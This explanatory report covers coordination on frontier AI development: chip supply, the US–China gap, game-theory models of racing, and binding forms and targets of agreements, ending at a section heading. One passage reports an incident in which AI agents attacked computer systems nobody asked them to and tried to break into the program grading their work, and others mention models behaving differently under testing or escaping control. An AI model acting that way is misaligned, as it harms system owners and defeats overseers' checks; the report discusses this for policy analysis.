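# Coordination among AI companies, governments and international bodies on advanced AI

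## Who builds and governs advanced AI

Coordination on advanced AI means that AI companies, governments and international bodies jointly decide how companies build, test and release frontier models, and how fast they develop them. Frontier models are among the most capable AI models in existence when they are built. Only a few firms can train them, and a few governments have power over the chips required. Advocates think coordination will affect how safely the world handles the arrival of much more capable AI. Others expect more from competition, a national lead or technical research.

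### The companies

Three American firms exist mainly to build models: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had other businesses before they began building models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) judges that the competition to build the most advanced models is mainly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In China, dozens of companies make competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI also specializes in AI, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are large technology firms with their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An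 agreement among three American companies would cover most of the American frontier, but one among three Chinese companies would leave out many capable rivals, which makes the Chinese government the more natural party on that side.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. Using data up to early 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later reports compare test scores instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. A small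 gap in scores can correspond to a long gap in time, because the last few points on a test are often the slowest to gain. In late November, Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

A lag of four to nine months fits most of this evidence, but it applies only to public models. Outsiders cannot compare the models that companies run internally before release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company ran its Mythos Preview internally before releasing it.

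China is also a major developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. An agreement that binds only the leading companies would therefore not stop similar capabilities from becoming publicly available a few months later.

### Compute and chips

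To train a model, a developer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over an enormous body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For an ordinary language model, engineers use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would take some 9,500 years to finish the job. About 35,000 such chips would take 100 days.

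More compute has improved models so reliably that a shortage of it is a serious handicap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Very few firms can supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, though AMD competes with it and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To print the finest circuits, it depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

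A government with authority over any of these firms can hold up the rest of the chain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep its export controls even while it seeks safety cooperation with China (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The same concentration could support an agreement, since inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas or software.

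This leverage has limits. According to Gul, Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese developers are getting more from less hardware. Controls can slow a rival and raise its costs, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply chain, which weakens later controls. Training runs are also not easy to spot, even though they need many thousands of chips. Anthropic considers them far easier to hide than missile silos, partly because the same hardware has many ordinary uses.

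### What each actor controls

Companies decide what to train, how long to test it, whether to release it and how much compute to use for safety research. They also hold most of the information about their models, so a regulator who wants to know how capable an unreleased model is must usually ask its developer or get the right to examine it.

Governments make law, control exports and guard national security. Most also run or could set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the United States, binding rules on frontier models have so far come mainly from states. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which govern what developers disclose about safety. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a compute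 threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Government would have the power to block a model that fails. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

Governments can also act without a law written for the purpose. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a personal newsletter post, reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

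International bodies have no laboratories or chips of their own. The United Nations is a forum for nearly every state, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes principles for AI policy, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes technical standards. None of the three can order a company to stop a training run. An international inspectorate has powers only where states grant them, as they did for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The European Union is an exception because its laws bind companies directly, so this report mostly treats it as a government.

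### Agreements, commitments, standards and treaties

People in this field often use these four words loosely, but the words differ in who makes the undertaking and what happens when someone breaks it.

| Term | Meaning | After a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Two or more parties each accept a duty or limit because the others do | Depends on its form: a court may enforce a contract, while a political understanding rests on trust | A common limit on the pace of development among several companies |
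| Commitment | A party's public promise about its own conduct; it is voluntary if no court or regulator can enforce it as such | Loss of reputation | Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's |
| Standard | A written specification of how to do or measure something | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | A shared test of whether a model helps with biological weapons |
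| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | Legal responsibility toward the other states, though often no court that can compel them | The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it remains a set of voluntary commitments. The number of signatures does not determine whether an agreement is binding. A standard may begin as optional guidance and become compulsory when a legislature writes it into law.

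### AI systems that help build AI

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic uses the term only for the end of that process, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, while Amodei applies it to what is already happening in the industry. "Full recursive self-improvement" is a clearer name for the endpoint.

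Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated its automation from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No work reached level 5. The estimate covers one company, and that company's own model did the grading, so the steep rise since February is better evidence than the exact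 percentage.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion after spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check that judgement. The report adds that much of this evidence allowed more than one interpretation.

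Automating part of a project speeds up the whole by less than it speeds up that part. If AI makes nine tenths of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only about five times faster, since 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3. This is known as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, Claude already produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. People also remain better than AI at choosing which problems to work on. If that advantage lasts, progress will be fast but people will still direct it. If they lose it, compute will determine the pace of progress, and agreements that take years to negotiate may describe models long out of date by the time they are finished.

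### The case for coordination and the case against

The central claim is that coordination among developers and governments affects how safe the transition to much more capable AI will be. In Amodei's account, the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can examine its inner workings and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. These precautions take time, and a company that takes them alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic concludes that a pause by a single laboratory would mostly change who is in the lead. A meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

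In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). The acceleration of AI research persuaded him, as did an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm. He is extrapolating from this single case and some milder ones.

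The contrary view is that other things matter more. Some people stress keeping a national lead, because if careful developers slow down, the least cautious will catch up, and an authoritarian state may build the most powerful systems first. Others trust competition, since companies can win staff and customers by being safer than their rivals. Still others put technical work first, because extra time helps little unless researchers know how to use it. Amodei accepts much of this. He opposes a general pause, says that job candidates who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice have led other companies to adopt it, and thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn too little about alignment from the models of that time. But he argues that they can learn enough from current models to make slowing down useful.

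Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed his call within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world much less united. Companies on both sides have commercial interests at stake. A leading company can gain from rules that hold back its challengers, which is why critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development uses.

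The size of the American lead limits what a purely American slowdown could achieve. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but the lead has averaged seven months. If American companies slowed down together while Chinese developers kept their present speed, the lead would run out well before the companies had gained that much time. It might last longer because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. Tighter export controls might also extend it. Otherwise, a delay that long would require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

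## Deciding whether competition makes an agreement necessary

AI companies need an agreement with each other only if they would take more risk without one. That depends on each company's best response to what it expects its rivals to do. In a race, each developer gives up some safety to gain by moving faster, but this describes several different situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and prefers to rush if it doesn't. Restraint may also be each side's best choice whatever the other does, in which case competition creates no need for an agreement.

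### A worked example

Suppose two companies are competing to build a very powerful model, and each chooses to be careful or fast. Each values its own success at 100, its rival's success at R, and a disaster at 0. The winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it was careful and a 35% chance if it was fast. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. The numbers are only illustrative.

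If both are careful, each company wins half the time, and 95% of wins are safe. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.95 × R, or 47.5 + 0.475R. The same reasoning gives the other three payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 + 0.475R | 19 + 0.52R |
| Fast | 52 + 0.19R | 32.5 + 0.325R |

Against a careful rival, a company does better by being careful when 47.5 + 0.475R > 52 + 0.19R, that is, when R is above about 16. Against a fast rival, it does better by being careful when 19 + 0.52R > 32.5 + 0.325R, that is, when R is above about 69. At every value of R, both companies prefer both being careful to both being fast. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when R is below about 16 and an assurance game when R is between about 16 and 69. Above about 69, being careful is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the rival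 does.

| R | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.25 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 35.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 39.8 | 45.5 | Assurance game |
| 80 | 85.5 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 58.5 | Careful play dominates |

R is high for a company that trusts its rival to use AI well or expects to share in the benefits. It is low for a company that expects to go bankrupt, or for a government that expects a hostile power to dominate it. Two companies could therefore be in an assurance game while their governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Because R depends on beliefs, distrust alone can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

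In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own, so an agreement has to change the payoffs. At R = 10, an expected penalty of more than 1.65 for going fast would make care a company's best choice if its rival was also careful, which turns the situation into an assurance game. An expected penalty above 11.55 would make care the best choice whatever the rival did. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be twice as large as it would be if they caught every one. The risk of losing future cooperation can also act as a penalty.

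In an assurance game, neither company wants to break an agreement that it believes the other is keeping, so evidence that the other is complying matters more than punishment. A company must believe its rival is at least 89% likely to be careful when R is 20, 45% when R is 40 and 12.5% when R is 60. Without that confidence, both may rush even though neither wants to.

If being careful is each company's best choice whatever the others do, the companies need no agreement to restrain each other, though they may still want to share tests or safety research. A government may still want rules, because a 5% chance of disaster remains and companies may consider only their own losses from a disaster.

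Real parties rarely have the same R. If one company's R is 10 and the other's is 40, the first will go fast regardless, and the other's best response is to go fast too. An agreement must therefore work for the party that minds losing most. If only one company holds back, the chance of disaster falls only from 35% to 29%, because the fast company usually wins.

### Five conditions for cooperation

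Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put this reasoning in a general form. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. The company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a, b, c and d are its payoffs in the four possible outcomes. Each term gives a condition that makes cooperation more likely.

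| Condition | Term | Value in the example at R = 40 | One way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival cooperates | Must exceed 45% | Give each side evidence of the other's conduct |
| Shared upside | a, the payoff if both cooperate | 66.5 | Share the benefits of safe development |
| Low exposure | b, the payoff from cooperating alone | 39.8 | Let a company withdraw quickly if its rival cheats |
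| Low advantage | c, the payoff from defecting alone | 59.6 | Fine companies that cut corners |
| Shared downside | d, the payoff if both defect | 45.5 | Make companies liable for the harm they cause |

A small change in incentives can greatly reduce the confidence that each company needs. At R = 40, an expected penalty of 5 for going fast lowers both c and d by 5, which reduces the required confidence from 45% to less than 6%. A company also has more reason to trust its rival when it sees that the rival has less to gain from cheating.

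Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by making their products less safe. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products costly. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds its assets. A law that strengthened these pressures could remove some of the need for an agreement among companies.

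Their framework treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, which they acknowledge is too simple. Companies can invest more or less in safety, fall short without intending to, and disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. A written limit needs to be clear enough for the parties to recognise a breach.

### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where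 e stands for enmity. An R of 40 in the two-company example corresponds to an enmity of 0.6.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, if one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster ε multiplied by the team's 1/n chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when capability matters less relative to cutting corners.

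Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

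More information can thus raise the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. If the second team is close behind, the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and when enmity is high, this happens more often than all the teams being weak. When enmity and μ are both low, as in the last column, public capabilities are safer than each team knowing only its own, but it is always safest if no team knows any capability, including its own.

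This is a weak argument against transparency in an agreement. The information in the model is about how capable each team is. An inspector who checks whether a company has completed its safety tests provides information about its conduct, which is what the players in an assurance game need. The model's teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to anything they learn later. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

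Their model also assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, while at m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. With high enmity, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in very decisive races. In one calculation, the switch comes at m = 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

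They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's missile production, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed that the race was close, which made the United States speed up. The cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

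Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. AI fits this case, because several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause harm.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), consider states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to use it safely. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it catches up. A hostile state that is somewhat behind but still capable may deploy the technology now, in which case catching up would lower the shared risk. Closing the gap between two rivals can therefore make a race more or less dangerous.

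They also find that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. In the two-company example at R = 40, suppose research cuts the risk from a fast winner from 35% to 20%. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 71.6, more than the 66.5 each company gets if both are careful, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies that trusted each other would have run a 5% risk without the research, but now both rush and run a 20% risk. If they had already been rushing, the same research would have made everyone safer. Safety research and limits on speed therefore work better together than either does alone.

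The number of companies also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect they would be better off if AGI never arrived. Mergers can reduce the risk in some of these cases, but they would also concentrate power.

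In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine whether two firms would slow down without government help. Each firm continually adjusts its speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they mainly study. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Hidden progress inside a company makes pacing harder to sustain.

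The level of risk at which firms would agree to slow down depends on what they count as a loss. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both develop at half speed, which is as fast as safety research advances. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the formulas imply that slowing down together is more profitable only when that risk exceeds about 10% a year. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. The public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk, so regulation could still be needed even if companies cooperated perfectly.

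Evolutionary models start with a population of companies using various strategies, and successful strategies spread as others copy them. The companies don't have to calculate the best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) sets out a basic version for AI, in which developers need a certain number of steps to reach their goal. Safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that affects only themselves. The fewer steps the goal requires, the sooner the race can end.

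### What happens when people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar model into an online game and analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending in each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% that varied between pairs.

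The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's last move mattered more. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is how people would behave in an assurance game. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely when both players had just chosen Safe, but that result was barely statistically significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned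 these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

The rules help explain why people gambled even when the maximum risk was 90%. In a nine-round game between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round and the other does not respond, the player who switched takes the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99. Any lead decides the race, so the race is very decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

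Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the game. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was always to play Unsafe. At 60% it was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% to start Safe and then copy. Copying can keep two players on whichever move they both start with, Safe or Unsafe, so an agreement may work better before rivals get used to neglecting safety.

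In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and versions of it with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the format of its answers could change its later choices. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to their opponents, and adding players had no consistent effect. Simulations like these are a poor guide to how companies would behave, and wargames with human players are more informative about political decisions.

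### Is AI development really a race?

Some critics doubt that being first is worth very much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company in second place can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. The competition may also have no end point, with AI companies continually trying to stay ahead of each other, as firms do in many industries.

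In the two-company example, if a fast company beat a careful one only 65% of the time instead of 80%, with the other numbers unchanged, careful play would dominate at every value of R. An advocate of an agreement should therefore have evidence that speed brings a substantial advantage.

The absence of a finish line is less of a problem. Askell and colleagues reply that companies still have reason to hurry if staying ahead brings at least a moderate advantage, especially when the gap between them is small. Several companies are close together at the AI frontier. AI that helps build its successors could also widen a small lead, which would make the competition more like a race with a finish line.

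Other critics accept that there is a race but deny that it is a prisoner's dilemma. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with an outcome in which nobody builds it. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control and D, a large negative number, if it does not. Let q be the probability of losing control. Pausing is the best reply to a pause when

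q > W ÷ (W + |D|).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

The post quotes two people who disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because even a few months' lead could be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead. Hunter Ash says nuclear deterrence works because a country can build the weapons without using them, whereas safety advocates themselves hold that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that paused could not retaliate if its rival secretly built one and kept control of it.

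The post's answer is that the cost of losing can't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not appear in the formula. This is correct in that model, but a higher cost of losing means each side needs more trust in the other before it pauses. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing control is worth −9 and q is 20%. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a side should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71%. Ash's worry about secret projects is therefore a strong argument for verification, and it would rule out an agreement only if verification could not provide that much confidence.

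The result also depends on the alternative being a pause. In the two-company example, one company always wins, and the value of the rival's success does determine which game the companies are playing. The same parties can therefore face different incentives when agreeing to stop than when agreeing to be careful.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether racing serves even the racer's own interests, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, some of the pressure to race comes from mistaken beliefs, and better information could reduce it without a formal agreement.

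Company leaders have described preferences that fit an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Leaders could say this without meaning it, and those who mean it could still race. The paper models two firms that would each stop if the other did, and it treats stopping as permanent. When neither firm is confident enough that the other is rational, they always race to disaster. With intermediate confidence, they may stop at once or race to disaster.

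Coordination becomes harder with more parties. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many developers can act independently, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Most of those projects could never have afforded to train a frontier model, so an agreement among the few companies that can may be enough for a time. It will need to cover more developers as the cost of reaching a dangerous level of capability falls.

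## Choosing what to limit and how binding to make it

Parties that need an agreement must decide what to limit and how binding to make it, and each choice affects the other. A company can change a promise in a week, so a promise suits a limit that may soon be out of date. States take years to negotiate a treaty, so it should contain limits that will still make sense a decade later, or a quick way to change them. How binding the agreement must be also depends on the parties' incentives. In an assurance game, each party prefers to comply if the others do, so a visible promise may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, so the agreement needs penalties, which usually means a contract, a law or a treaty.

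### Forms of agreement

| Form | Who can make it | How fast | What binds the parties | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral conditional promise ("we will wait if our rivals do") | One company or state | Days to weeks | Reputation, and the loss of the rivals' restraint | Rivals never meet the condition, or the parties dispute whether they have |
| Industry standard | Companies, usually through a standards body | Months to years | Customers, insurers, and any law or contract that requires it | Members agree only on what they already do |
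| Pledge to a government | Companies and a government | Weeks to months | Reputation and fear of official displeasure | Vague wording, or a government that loses interest |
| National law | A legislature, often with a regulator | Months to years | Courts, fines and inspectors | It comes too late or misses foreign developers |
| Bilateral understanding | Two governments | Months | Each side's ability to retaliate | The two sides read it differently, or relations sour |
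| Treaty | States | Years | International law, inspections and sanctions | Important states stay out or leave |
| Joint project | Companies or states that pool staff and chips | Years | Shared control of the hardware and the models | Partners fight over control while outsiders keep racing |

More binding limits tend to take longer to adopt, though these examples are only a rough guide. Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period for its new models in November 2026 by announcing it. Amodei complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The first limits in SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would apply from April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call that very fast for a law but fear it may still be too late. They support the bill and have advised one of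 its sponsors. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

A conditional promise is the most neglected of these forms. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unconditional, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic could also promise to wait 60 days once certain named rivals did the same. It would lose little if they refused, and in an assurance game the promise could be enough to change what everyone does. Outsiders would have to be able to check whether the rivals had met the condition, and competition law may restrict what companies can arrange among themselves.

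A binding agreement can still have adjustable limits. The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now. The head of the treaty's technical body could change urgent limits immediately, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. States would negotiate the purpose and procedure once, and specialists would keep the limits up to date.

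### What an agreement can limit

Training compute is the easiest thing to limit in advance. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and inspectors can count the chips. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so they use compute as a substitute. The substitute is imperfect because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and a company can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses no training compute.

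A capability threshold targets the danger directly. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants legal thresholds that block companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety and security. But testers can only examine a model that is at least partly trained. They may also miss an ability because they asked the wrong questions or the model behaved differently during the test.

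Regulators can combine the two measures, using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what happens to them. Existing laws use compute as a trigger for duties. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is 10²⁵ operations, and California's transparency law starts at 10²⁶.

Limits on release mainly prevent misuse by outsiders. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. But a company that holds back a model can still use it internally to write code and run experiments. If the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, or a model that escapes its developer's control, a limit on release comes too late. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess risks whenever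 they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.

An agreement can also restrict the use of AI to build AI. For example, it can require a waiting period before a new model may help with research, or cap the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. SB 27 contains both measures, though its drafters have not yet filled in the percentage or the length of the wait. A weakness of a percentage cap is that it lets research compute grow with the company's total. Under a 40% cap, a company with 100,000 chips may use 40,000 for research, and if it doubles its total, it may use 80,000. Lifland and colleagues add that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, so a company with several kinds of chip could assign them in whatever way makes its research share look smallest.

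The last option is to limit the rate of progress directly, for example by allowing only a certain gain in capability each year. This is closest to what advocates of pacing want, but there is no agreed scale for comparing one year's gain with another's. Companies can more easily slow the inputs to progress. Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Outsiders can check a start date fairly easily, but they would find it harder to tell how much of the delay the company spent preparing a better training run.

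### Turning a compute cap into hardware

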